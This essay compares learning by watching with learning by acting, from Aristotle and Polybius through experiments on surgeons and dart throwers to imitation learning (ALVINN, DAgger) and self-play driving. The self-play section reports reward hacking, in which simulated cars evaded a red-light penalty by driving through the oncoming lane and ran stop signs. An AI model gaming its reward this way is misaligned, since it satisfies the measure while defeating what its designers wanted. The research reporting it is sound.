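In book 1, chapter 4 of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle lists what a speaker must know to advise a city on revenue, war, defence, trade and legislation. First-hand experience of affairs at home can't give the speaker a comprehensive view of revenue, so he must also take an interest in methods that other countries have worked out. To advise on war, the speaker must have studied other countries' wars and how they ended, because similar causes are likely to have similar results. Travel books help with legislation because they describe the laws and customs of other peoples, and historians' research is also useful to political speakers.

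An Athenian who had managed the city's revenues for twenty years would know one system very well, but he could not learn from that alone whether a tax that worked in Athens would work in a city without a large harbour. Here the person with experience is the one who lacks knowledge, and more years in the same office would not supply it. But Aristotle is describing what a speaker needs to give counsel, and neither passage suggests that reading teaches someone to carry out a decision.

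### Lipsius on use and memory

Justus Lipsius, a scholar from the Low Countries, organized these ideas into a scheme in his *Politica* of 1589. *Justus Lipsius*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts a description of the work as little more than a compendium of quotations, so his scheme is better evidence of how educated people read the ancient writers than of a new discovery about learning.

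In *Six Books of Politics or Civil Doctrine* (English translation, 1594), Lipsius says that prudence has two parents, use and memory. He defines use as knowledge of affairs that we have "either seen or had the handling of" (spelling corrected), and memory as the same sort of knowledge about things we have heard or read. He calls use the father because it is more certain, and cites the last chapter of Aristotle's *Ethics* for the claim that anyone who wants to be skilled in government needs it.

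Lipsius's "use" covers both doing and watching. An ambassador at a peace negotiation and the secretary who sits through it both have use of it, while someone who reads the minutes has only memory. The distinction is between people who were present and people who received a report. But Lipsius also praises use for teaching us through our own harms rather than other people's, which applies to an ambassador whose mistake ruins the talks but not to the secretary who watches him make it. He doesn't seem to notice this difference, so we can't infer from his preference for use whether the ambassador learns more than the secretary.

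Lipsius then argues for memory on much the same grounds as Polybius, whom he lists among his sources. Learning through one's own experience is a "long, and dangerous" journey that people usually complete only in old age. Learning from history is easier and broader, and more people can do it. In his letter to princes at the front of the book, he adds that living advisers may not always give honest counsel. He tells of King Alphonsus, who, when asked who the best counsellors were, answered "the dead", meaning good authors, who neither flatter nor conceal. Polybius would have objected that dead authors can also be wrong, for example about Mantinea.

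Lipsius defines prudence as understanding and discretion about what to desire or refuse, in public and in private. This definition includes choice but doesn't mention command. Reading could more plausibly make someone prudent under this definition than under Aquinas's, so part of the disagreement about reading is a disagreement about what prudence includes.

### Lessons that people can learn only once

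The argument from harm has a modest form and an ambitious one. The modest form is that people should prefer to learn from other people's misfortunes because they suffer less that way, even if they also learn less. This is hard to dispute, but it allows that a person who survived his own misfortunes would be more prudent.

The ambitious form applies to lessons that a person loses the chance to use by learning them firsthand. Regulus learned to distrust success by losing his army and his freedom, so he had no army left when he could have used the lesson. A general who knows this while he still commands must have learned it from something other than his own ruin. Smaller losses may teach part of it. Serving under a commander who fails may also teach part of it, as with the 2,000 Romans who escaped, who had shared the danger but had not chosen the battle.

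First-hand experience can also mislead people about rare disasters. Suppose that one campaign in twenty of a certain kind ends in ruin. A general who fights ten of them has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it happen (0.95 to the tenth power), and if he never does, the danger will look small from his own record. A reader who studies two hundred such campaigns can expect to find about ten disasters. Histories give a skewed sample because writers prefer dramatic events, but a run of personal victories may be a worse one. Regulus had won at sea and on land, and he seems to have learned from those victories that he could dictate terms.

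None of this proves that readers learn the lesson. Experimenters have since measured how much people learn from others' failures, but Polybius had only examples, and one counts against him because the commanders in it ignored what others knew. After Regulus's defeat, the Romans sent a fleet to rescue the survivors. On the way home, the ships' captains repeatedly warned the commanders about the season and about the outer coast of Sicily, which was rugged and had few safe anchorages. The commanders sailed there anyway, and a storm left only 80 of 364 ships.

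A commander who had already lost ships on that coast might have listened, since Polybius grants that a person's own errors are more striking than other people's. But Polybius also thinks the Romans had met disaster at sea this way many times, and would continue to until they stopped believing they could sail anywhere in any season.

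## Dart throwers and surgeons

Unlike Polybius, psychologists can randomly assign people to watch or act, and hospitals keep records of who operated on whom and whether the patient lived. Except in surgery, the tasks are mostly small and the stakes low, but the results help show the difference between how much people learn and how much they think they have learned.

### What watching does to confidence

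In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) asked 500 people about ways of learning a new skill, and 72 per cent called watching others the most effective. They then ran six experiments with 2,225 participants, mainly to find out whether repeated watching raises people's confidence more than their ability.

In one experiment, participants saw a three-second video of someone hitting the bull's-eye of a dartboard, either once or twenty times in a row. Some then predicted what they would score with a single dart, and others threw one. People who had seen the video once expected 34 points out of 100 on average, and people who had seen it twenty times expected 44. The throwers scored 27 after one viewing and 21 after twenty, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

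The same thing happened when each participant made both a prediction and an attempt. People who had watched a moonwalk twenty times expected strangers to rate their own at 4.5 out of 10, against 3.2 for people who had watched it once. The strangers gave the two groups 3.3 and 3.6 respectively. In a computer game where players traced a maze with reversed controls, people predicted an average score of 68 per cent after twenty viewings and 56 per cent after one, but actually scored 49 and 48 per cent.

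The extra confidence seems to come from seeing what the performer does. Kardas and O'Brien showed people a video of a man pulling a tablecloth out from under some dishes. Watching it repeatedly made them feel they had learned more, but not if the video was cropped to hide the man. Spending longer reading instructions for the trick didn't make people more confident either.

In the last experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum watched someone juggle bowling pins twenty times and rated how much they had learned. Some of them then held the pins for a minute without juggling. Their average rating fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale, while the ratings of people who wrote an explanation of the juggling, or read the pins' weight and dimensions, hardly changed. Feeling the pins was enough to make people more modest, though presumably no better at juggling. They hadn't made a decision, failed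 at anything or borne a loss.

These experiments are weaker evidence against watching than they may seem. They compare people who watched a little with people who watched a lot. Nobody practised, so the experiments can't show how much better practice would have been. Each person also made only one attempt. Kardas and O'Brien accept that watching is better than nothing and suggest that people who have watched a lot might improve faster once they start to practise. The videos repeated one flawless performance, whereas someone who follows a city council for years sees many different decisions, including bad ones.

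The experiments do show a danger in watching that Polybius didn't consider. Deciding whether to attempt something is itself a practical judgment, and people who overrate what they have learned will make it badly. Kardas and O'Brien worry about people who watch a few videos on home repair and then don't call an expert. In Aquinas's terms, watching could weaken docility, since people who think they know how to do something are less likely to ask for advice.

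### Surgeons and their colleagues

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) uses surgical records to make a comparison over years of real practice. It covers 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who performed a new kind of bypass operation. The surgeon attaches a vessel that carries blood around a blockage while the heart keeps beating, rather than stopping the heart as in the older operation. This is easier on the patient but requires more dexterity. The data cover 6,516 operations between October 1999 and September 2009, beginning soon after the procedure was introduced. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, as about 3 per cent did.

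For each operation, the researchers counted the surgeon's earlier successes and failures, and those of the other surgeons at the same hospital. They estimated how each count was related to the patient's odds of dying, adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses, for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and for the date. The table shows their estimates, converted into the change in the odds of death associated with one more earlier operation of each kind.

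| One more earlier operation | Change in the odds of death | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower | Significant at the 5% level |
| The surgeon's own failure | 19% higher | Significant at the 5% level |
| A colleague's success | Almost none | Not significant |
| A colleague's failure | 3.5% lower | Significant only at the 10% level |

Surgeons therefore did better after their colleagues' patients had died, but worse after their own had. Operating still helped overall, because successes were much more common than deaths. When KC and colleagues counted all of a surgeon's earlier operations together, each was associated with about 0.2 per cent lower odds of death, though this estimate was also significant only at the 10 per cent level.

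KC and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, which concerns how people account for success and failure. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, such as a very sick patient, and other people's failures on a lack of skill or effort. A surgeon who blames a death on bad luck sees no reason to change anything, but a colleague may ask what went wrong.

The explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it, because nobody recorded how the surgeons accounted for the deaths or what they knew about each other's cases. A surgeon who had failing eyesight or had begun to receive sicker patients would also have more deaths both earlier and later, without having learned anything wrong from them. The researchers found no significant link between a surgeon's past failures and the measured risk of his patients, which makes sicker patients a less likely explanation,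 but they concede they can't rule out unmeasured changes of this kind. Deaths at other hospitals made no significant difference. This fits the idea that surgeons learned from cases they could hear about, though a hospital might also have tightened its procedures after a death.

The more successes a surgeon had, the less his own failures harmed his later results. The researchers estimated that after about 276 successes, an additional failure would be associated with better results. The average surgeon in the data performed only 92 of these operations, so only the busiest could have reached that point.

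KC et al. also found that a surgeon's own failures and his colleagues' failures worked better together than separately. They take this to mean that seeing others fail makes people readier to admit their own part in a failure. But the same estimate could also mean that a surgeon's own failures help him learn from his colleagues'. When the model allows for the combined effect, colleagues' failures bring no detectable benefit to a surgeon who has never lost a patient, and the benefit grows with each patient he loses. Perhaps a surgeon must lose a patient before he knows what to look for in a colleague's account of a death. This resembles the suggestion that readers of Polybius need some experience of war before they can use his histories.

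Everyone in the study was also performing the operation, so the study doesn't show whether a medical student who only watched could learn to do it. But it is evidence against the idea that people learn more from their own failures than from other people's.

### Being told that one is wrong

Experiments can test this idea without the complications of a hospital. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reported five studies with 1,674 participants. *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) describes the main task in detail. Participants guessed which of two symbols stood for an animal in an ancient script. The researchers invented the script, so they could tell people at random that all their answers were right or that all were wrong. Since there were only two options, "incorrect" revealed the answer as fully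 as "correct" did. People who had been told they were wrong did worse on a later test with the same symbols.

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-esteem. They found the same weakness outside the invented script, in a customer service quiz given to more than 300 telemarketers, which Eskreis-Winkler describes in the short article *Oops!*. If self-esteem is the problem, people should learn more easily from other people's failures, and the researchers report that they do. Chicago Booth, the business school where Fishbach works, published the team's explanation that others can often learn from our failures more easily because our own "ego is involved".

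The difference in test scores has held up well. Keith and colleagues found it again in both of their experiments, which had 520 participants in total. *Learning from failure* (2024), which reports six experiments with 1,306 participants, also found it repeatedly. But people sometimes learn something from failure. In *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback*, Gok and Fyfe (2022) tested 203 students. Those told in the original wording that they were wrong later got 69 per cent of the questions right, compared with 93 per cent for those told that they were right and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In a second experiment, people who had failed and people who had succeeded gave about the same answers when asked how much the first round had undermined their self-esteem. This is evidence against the proposed explanation, although Gok and Fyfe suspect that their altered display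 confused some participants.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* points out a more basic problem with the invented script. Suppose that half the people in each group learn from the feedback and the other half ignore it and stick to their first answers. Everyone told "correct" will get full marks, including those who learned nothing, while those told "incorrect" will average 50 per cent, even though both groups learned equally. The commentary also describes an experiment that produced the same difference in scores without any feedback before the test. In *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently"*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach answer that consistency explains the results of some tasks but not of their original one, because people there had no reason to stick to a first guess after learning that it was wrong. People ought to drop a guess they know is wrong, but if the difference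 can appear without feedback, the scores on this task can't by themselves show that people learned less from failure.

Keith and colleagues also found conditions under which the difference shrank. They paid everyone on the same scale but described it in two ways. Some participants heard that they would earn 50 cents for each correct answer on the test, and others that they would start with two dollars and lose 50 cents for each wrong one. With the second description, people who had failed did better than chance, and their scores no longer differed significantly from those of people who had succeeded. Average scores across both groups were about the same under either description, so the threat of loss seems to have helped people who had failed and, if anything, held back people who had succeeded. Showing people the right answer after each question also narrowed the difference, though less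 clearly.

Outside the laboratory, people may never look at the result. In a later review, *You Think Failure Is Hard? So Is Learning From It*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach mention investors who stop checking their accounts when the market falls. Though these investors chose, acted and lost money, they may know less about the loss than a stranger who reads the figures.

People also seem to overestimate how often success follows failure. In two experiments reported in *Success follows failure less often than expected, study finds* (2024), participants who learned how rarely people succeed in rehabilitation and drug treatment programmes became more willing to fund them, presumably because they had assumed that people would learn much of what they needed just from failing.

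### The weight of one's own results

People might learn more accurately from consequences they have borne than from those they have watched others bear, or their own experience might only influence them more strongly. To tell which is true, a study has to make the two kinds of evidence equally informative. Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues (2008) did this in *The tree of experience in the forest of information* by using games in which players changed partners at random.

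In the first game, 72 Swedish students played in sessions of twelve, split into three groups of four. Each player picked a number from 1 to 7. The higher the lowest number in a group, the more everyone in the group earned, but a player lost money by picking a number above the lowest. The game is like a meeting that can't start until the last person arrives, where everyone wants to start on time but nobody wants to come early and wait for the others. After each round, all twelve players saw everyone's choices, and the computer formed new groups at random.

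A player's next partners could come from any group, so the choices of the eight people in the other groups were as good a guide to the next round as those of the three people he had just played with. But players gave their own group about twice as much weight. Simonsohn and colleagues estimate that a player who weighed all the choices equally would have earned about 82 Swedish crowns, while the actual average was 73.

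The other two experiments used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Only the last partner's behaviour detectably influenced what a player did next. Inattention doesn't explain this. In one experiment, players later recalled how everyone had behaved almost as accurately as they recalled their own partners' behaviour. In the other, they wrote down every player's choice after each round.

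On this evidence, personal experience influences people more than observation does, but it is no more accurate. Players' own partners were no better a guide to the next round than other players' partners. Simonsohn and colleagues suspect that emotion explains the difference in influence, which fits Aristotle's remark that pleasure and pain can distort judgments about what to do. But players in the prisoner's dilemma may not have misjudged anything. Someone whose partner has just betrayed him may be too annoyed to cooperate with the next person, whatever he expects that person to do.

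Simonsohn and colleagues review an earlier experiment by Schotter and Merlo in which some people made repeated attempts at a problem with one correct answer while others watched. When everyone then tried a similar problem for more money, the watchers did better. Schotter and Merlo suggested that the people who had practised attended only to what they had earned, while the watchers also considered what other choices would have earned. Simonsohn and colleagues also describe studies in which people who sampled a gamble gave too little weight to rare outcomes, while people who read a description of the odds gave them too much. A general who has never met a rare disaster is in the same position as the people who sampled the gamble.

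Force can still be useful. The players in the prisoner's dilemma knew what the others had done but didn't act on it. Something similar seems to have happened with pensions after the collapse of Enron, whose employees had put much of their retirement money into its shares. Simonsohn and colleagues cite a study which found that American workers at other firms barely changed how much they invested in their own employers. They would probably have acted if they had lost their own savings, just as people who have been through a natural disaster tend to prepare better for the next one.

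This suggests that bearing consequences themselves may help people act on judgments they could have reached by watching, which fits Aquinas's account. But it equally encourages them to act on mistaken judgments, as when a player who has met one uncooperative partner expects too little from everyone else.

### From darts to moral judgment

Dart throwing is the least like moral judgment of these tasks. The watchers lacked mainly bodily knowledge, such as the weight of a pin or the timing of a release, and few moral decisions depend on such knowledge. But telling a friend that his business is failing takes timing and tone, so someone who has watched others do it may similarly overrate his own ability. Kardas and O'Brien didn't test tasks like this.

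Surgery is closer to prudence than dart throwing is, because surgeons deliberate under uncertainty and answer to someone for the result. But the Massachusetts data measure only whether patients survived an operation that a surgeon had already decided to perform. If a surgeon wisely refused to operate on a frail patient, that decision doesn't appear in the records. The study treats surgery as a craft with a given goal and measures only how well surgeons reach it.

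The games come closest in subject matter because they involve trust and cooperation, although the players were strangers with little money at stake. The games also gave clear and immediate results, which moral life often doesn't. A father who was strict with his son may not know for twenty years whether this was wise, and even then he can't know how his son would have turned out with a gentler upbringing.

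The finding that people learn poorly from their own failures is the most likely to carry over, provided that the surgeons' self-serving explanations are the real cause. A surgeon can't deny that his patient has died, so he can only dispute the reason. Someone who has treated a colleague unfairly can also deny that he did anything wrong, which gives him more ways to avoid the lesson. The people who watched him have less reason to look for excuses than he does.

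## A car that copied a human driver

Unlike a surgeon watching a colleague, an untrained neural network has no earlier practice to draw on. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began training such a network to steer a van. He recognised that examples of good driving alone would not teach the network everything it needed to learn.

### Learning to steer in five minutes

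Pomerleau's system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered the Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van with computers on board. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* in 1988, learned from artificial pictures of roads rather than from a human driver. He wrote a program to draw 1,200 of them because it would have been difficult to collect real pictures in enough kinds of light and weather. Each came with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After about half an hour of training, the network could drive the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. His colleagues had needed many months to reach a similar standard by writing the rules themselves, though their system drove twice as fast.

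Real roads didn't always look like the drawings, and a network trained on gentle bends went wrong on sharp ones. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, written around 1990, Pomerleau describes training the network on a person's driving instead. While someone drove the van, a computer paired each camera image with the direction the driver was steering at that moment. This was behavior cloning, done live during the drive.

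The network was tiny by present standards, with just under 5,000 adjustable connections. An image of 30 by 32 pixels supplied 960 numbers, five intermediate units combined them, and 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. After each image, the computer compared the network's output with the driver's steering and adjusted the connections to bring the two closer.

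A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so almost every image shows the road from there, and the correct response is to follow it. A network that trains only on these images has no example of how the road looks from a metre too far to the left, or of how to steer back. When the network drives, its small errors will sooner or later take the van there. Pomerleau warned in 1988 that a network learning from a human would need examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving. A sloppier driver who kept drifting and correcting would have supplied some examples of recovery, but the network would have copied the drifting too.

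He solved this by creating the missing situations artificially. The computer shifted each image seven times to each side, in steps of 25 centimetres, to imitate what the camera would have seen from up to 1.75 metres away. Nearby things move across the view more than distant ones when a camera moves, so the program shifted the pixels at the bottom of the image further than those at the top. It then adjusted the driver's recorded steering for each shifted image to allow for the displacement. Each image from a good driver became 15 examples, 14 of which showed positions the driver had not been in.

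Long straight roads caused a second problem. They produce hundreds of nearly identical images, and a network that trains on them loses what it learned about curves and steers straight ahead. Pomerleau therefore kept a stock of 200 examples and replaced 15 at a time. He discarded the ten that the network already handled best and five chosen at random. The driver sometimes steered wrongly for a moment, and without the random discards these mistakes would have piled up in the stock, because the network never managed to learn them.

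Training took about five minutes, while a person drove at roughly four miles per hour. The network could then steer along parts of the road it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. These networks drove the van for up to half a mile, until it reached the end of the road or a difficult intersection.

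ALVINN is a success for learning by watching, since the network never controlled the van during its training. But Pomerleau supplied what the driver's example left out: which error the van was likely to make, how the road would look afterwards and how a driver should respond. He could do this because being too far to one side is a simple error, and the correction can be calculated. It would be harder to work out from a record of a skilled negotiator's meetings how each would have gone after a tactless remark.

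### Distribution shift and compounding error

The weakness Pomerleau corrected is a case of distribution shift, in which the situations a learner meets in use differ from those it was trained on. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) uses the older term "covariate shift" and explains that the learner trains on situations the expert gets into, but in use faces the situations it gets into itself.

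Students also meet unfamiliar questions in examinations, but a wrong answer doesn't change the questions that follow. A driver who turns the wheel too far changes what he sees next, and if the new view is unfamiliar, he is more likely to make another mistake. This is called compounding error. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much it can worsen a learner's performance.

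Ross and Bagnell considered a task with a fixed number of successive decisions, called the horizon and written *H*. Each decision has a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose a policy trained by behavior cloning departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of ε in the situations the expert meets. They proved that the policy's expected total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as ε*H*². If mistakes did not affect later situations, the excess would be at most ε*H*.

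A small example shows where the extra *H* comes from. Suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance of making a mistake at each step and earns a reward of 1 for every step it gets right. Suppose also that a mistake forfeits the reward for that step and for all later ones. The policy then earns its reward at step *t* only if it has made no mistake in the first *t* steps, which has a probability of 0.999 to the power of *t*. The expected loss is the full reward minus the sum of these probabilities:

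loss = *H* − (0.999 + 0.999² + 0.999³ + … + 0.999^*H*)

The sum in brackets is about 95.1 for 100 steps and about 631.7 for 1,000 steps. If the policy instead recovers at the next step, each mistake adds only 1 to the loss, so the expected loss is 0.001 times the number of steps.

| Steps | Expected loss if one mistake forfeits all later reward | Expected loss if the learner recovers at the next step |
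|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

When the task becomes ten times longer, the loss becomes ten times larger for the policy that recovers, but about 75 times larger for the one that doesn't. In a longer task, the policy that doesn't recover is more likely to make a mistake and loses more when it does. Its chance of making a mistake rises from about 10 per cent over 100 steps to 63 per cent over 1,000, and its average loss when it makes one rises from about 51 to about 580.

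If the loss had grown with the square of the horizon, it would have been 100 times larger. The actual increase was smaller because the policy cannot lose the same reward twice. While the chance of any mistake is still small, the loss stays close to half of ε*H*², which is 5 in the shorter task. The theorem allows a loss of up to ε*H*² because mistakes may not be evenly spread. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of a mistake at the first of 100 steps, and none afterwards, has the same average error rate of 0.001, but its expected loss is 10.

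The bound describes the worst case. In a later paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that some problems do produce a loss of this size, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. Later theorems add such assumptions and reach milder conclusions. Even without them, the bound doesn't mean that every program that copies an expert will fail at long tasks. In the example, the outcome depends on whether the learner can recover.

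### Letting the learner drive

Pomerleau had to guess which situations his network would get into. Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner find them, using a method called Dataset Aggregation (DAgger) that works in rounds.

In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on a record of it by ordinary behavior cloning. The learner then performs the task while a computer records every situation the learner gets into. The expert labels each situation with the action he would have taken, and the learner trains again on the old and new examples together. The resulting policy performs the task in the next round, and the process repeats. At the end, the engineer keeps whichever policy does best in a separate test.

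For the woman learning to drive, this would mean steering the car herself while her father called out how he would steer at each moment. Ross and colleagues also allow the expert to take control some of the time in early rounds, since a beginner may otherwise spend most of the lesson in situations a better driver would never get into.

DAgger keeps the situations the learner reached but replaces the learner's actions in them with the expert's. A bad choice is therefore useful only because of the situation it led to. This bears on the difficulty about Aquinas's word "aright", because in DAgger even bad decisions help form a good policy, provided that someone who knows better says what to do next.

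Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human expert supplied the steering. The program received a coarse version of the screen, 25 by 19 pixels, and output a steering direction five times a second while the kart moved at a fixed speed. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 examples.

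A program trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more laps. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually shifts control from the expert to the learner, still fell about twice per lap after all twenty rounds.

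The other game was Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and gaps. The expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could calculate the consequences of each move. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. A program that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert had never been in that position and so had never shown how to get out of it. More recordings of the expert didn't help. Training with DAgger put the character in that position and recorded what the expert would do there, so the program learned to free him. The character eventually travelled an average of about 3,000 units per stage, out of roughly 4,200.

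The best result in this game came from a version in which the expert shared control at first, with its share halving each round. The difference was small (3,030 units against 2,980), but Ross and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. A beginner on its own produces many examples of being stuck in the same place. If an expert occasionally frees the character, the learner still meets the obstacle but also goes on to meet other situations.

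These experiments come close to the comparison that studies of people can't make. The expert and the type of learner were the same in both conditions, and more data from the expert didn't close the gap. The conditions differed in whose actions had led to the situations in the data. This difference seemed to matter less in a third experiment, in which a program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess about the previous letter to help with the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, and DAgger raised it to only 85.5 per cent. As Ross and colleagues observe, earlier guesses affect only a small part of what this program sees next, whereas a kart's steering affects nearly all of it.

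DAgger requires no reward. Nobody told the program that it had fallen off the track, and Ross and colleagues designed the method for cases where the true cost of an action may be unknown. The program acted on its own choices and faced the situations that resulted, but its training did not reward or penalize it for them. Since the training also discarded its actions, the benefit must have come from the situations. ALVINN's shifted images show that a program can learn from such situations without acting to reach them, if somebody can work out beforehand which ones will matter.

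The method requires an expert who is available throughout and knows what to do in trouble he would not have got into himself. This requirement is hard to meet, because a father who drives well but has never skidded may give his daughter poor advice when she skids.

DAgger also can't do much about mistakes that even the expert couldn't quickly correct. The guarantee that Ross and colleagues prove depends on how much a single mistake would add to the total loss if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If he could recover within a few steps, the learner's total loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. If he couldn't, the guarantee may be no better than the one for behavior cloning. The expert never drives a metre off course or into a ditch, but his advice is useful only when the van is a metre off course. After his defeat, Regulus was also in a position where an expert's advice could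 not help.

### Self-play in simulated traffic

Since about 2025, several groups have trained driving policies without any expert, using reinforcement learning in simulated traffic. In self-play, the same policy controls many cars at once, and each car earns rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for collisions. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen point out in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) that reinforcement learning takes far more driving than anyone could safely do on real roads, but simulation makes it possible. There the learner can crash without harming anyone, which would have answered Polybius's main objection to first-hand experience.

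Gigaflow is the best-known of these systems. Sisask and colleagues report that its developers measured more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. In that test, however, the policy drove among copies of itself, while real traffic includes other kinds of driver.

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried a similar approach on a map of their own city. Their two models trained for eight to ten days each and accumulated 57 and 630 years of driving. In one set of tests in CARLA, a driving simulator with its own maps, the models scored 29 and 30, while Gigaflow scored 93. They were about a tenth of Gigaflow's size, though the researchers' early trials suggested that size made little difference.

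One problem was reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to drive round the line by using the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 traffic-light violations by one of the models and attributed 16 per cent of them to this manoeuvre. They attributed the rest to a difference between their rule and CARLA's for cars that have crossed the line but not yet entered the junction when the light changes. The policy also ran stop signs, because the reward gave it no reason to stop unless another car was coming.

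A human example would have prevented some of this, since drivers who stop at red lights don't do it to avoid touching a line. The rewards specified only part of what the researchers wanted, and the cars had no way to learn the rest.

This kind of practice doesn't remove distribution shift either. Cars that had learned on the streets of Tartu sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns in CARLA, even when they had room to finish, and the researchers suspect that the training map had no turns like these. In earlier trials, the models made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers began to vary how strongly each simulated car responded to its controls. A learner that acts gets to know the situations its own actions lead to in the world where it practises, but it may be used in a different one.

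Another problem is that a car trained among copies of itself can adopt any habit, as long as the copies share it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe policies that drive effectively by conventions people would find alien. They trained their own policy by self-play but also rewarded it for staying close to a small sample of human driving. Thirty minutes of demonstrations were enough for it to coordinate with recorded human drivers it had not trained on. Comparable imitation methods use about 2,500 times as much data, or about 1,250 hours. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses the same problem by using a large model of human driving to reward the policy for behaving as people do.

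Other developers use no human driving in this part of the training. The self-play policy in *TerraTransfer* (2026) learned from road maps alone, without recorded journeys. Self-play itself may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with training a single car among a mix of replayed traffic and cars that followed a simple rule. The two methods performed about equally well on average, although the self-play policies had received twice as many training updates. The learner may need to drive among other cars, but those cars may not have to be copies of it.

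On this evidence, practice can teach a program to control a car and avoid collisions with little or no help from human examples. Human examples also show how people on the road expect one another to behave, which a program can't learn by practicing with copies of itself. Thirty minutes of human examples is very little, but getting even that much requires access to people.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

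Practice uses more resources when a robot has to handle objects. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that each real attempt takes time, equipment, energy and often a person's effort to supervise the robot and set everything back in place. A failure may break something or leave the robot in a position from which it can't continue. It may also be hard to interpret. If a gripper closes without securing a cup, the robot may have misjudged where the cup was, chosen a bad grip or moved too late. Like the Carthaginian generals on the hill, the robot can be present at a failure without learning its cause.

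Researchers nevertheless want robots to improve in this way. The full title of *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes its subject as "a VLA That Learns From Experience". A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a policy that chooses movements based on camera images and verbal instructions. Because such robots still commonly start by learning from demonstrations, it matters how much of the trouble with copying comes from compounding error. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a variant of DAgger to investigate this in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*.

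A robot that learns by imitation usually predicts a sequence of movements and carries out several of them before it looks again. It is often more successful this way than if it looks after every movement, which is odd, because one would expect looking more often to help. The usual explanation is that errors compound, and a robot that makes fewer separate decisions has fewer chances to go astray. If this is right, reducing compounding error by other means should remove the advantage of looking less often.

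Zeng and colleagues tried two such methods on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg, inserts it and screws it in. The simpler method was to provide more demonstrations, which are more likely to cover the situations the robot will get into. The other was human-gated DAgger, in which the robot attempts the task, a person reviews each failure and marks when an expert should have stepped in, and the expert completes the task from that moment. Zeng's team ran three rounds of this, each adding 40 corrections to the original 200 demonstrations.

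With only 100 demonstrations, compounding error mattered a good deal. Even a robot that had copied a simple, consistent expert did best when it made four movements between looks. Beyond 200 demonstrations, adding more changed the best interval only slightly. The corrections also changed it slightly for the robot that had copied the consistent expert, but not noticeably for one whose expert behaved more like a person.

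Compounding error may still have caused many of the robot's failures. Zeng and colleagues measured its effect on how often a robot should look, and some of their remedies raised the overall success rate without changing that frequency. They tested these remedies on only one task, though they expect the result to extend to others.

Whether the expert relied on something the robot couldn't see made a larger difference. The robots in this part of the study saw only the two most recent camera frames. If an expert paused before inserting the leg, a robot copying him could not detect how long it had already been pausing, and some robots kept lining up the leg until they ran out of time. The corrections fixed missed insertions and bad screwing but not this repetition, because the expert hesitated in the corrections too. When Zeng and colleagues let the robots see more of the recent past, looking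 frequently became the better policy, or close to it, on all four of their simulated tasks.

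## When an expert's examples are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behavior cloning can keep its loss from growing with the square of the horizon, which Ross and Bagnell's bound allows. That possibility had made copying seem a poor way to learn a long task. The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that it uses one policy throughout the task instead of learning a separate one for each step. Under these assumptions, letting the learner act brings no general advantage.

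Other researchers have since proved that when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does, copying can fail far worse than Ross and Bagnell's bound allows. The assumptions behind these results help show what, if anything, a learner must learn by acting.

### Copying without the quadratic penalty

Foster and colleagues studied behavior cloning with logarithmic loss, which developers already use to train language models. The policy gives a probability to each possible action, and its penalty is log(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the expert's action. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The penalties over a run add up to the same formula applied to the probability of the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training favours policies that give high probability to the expert's complete runs.

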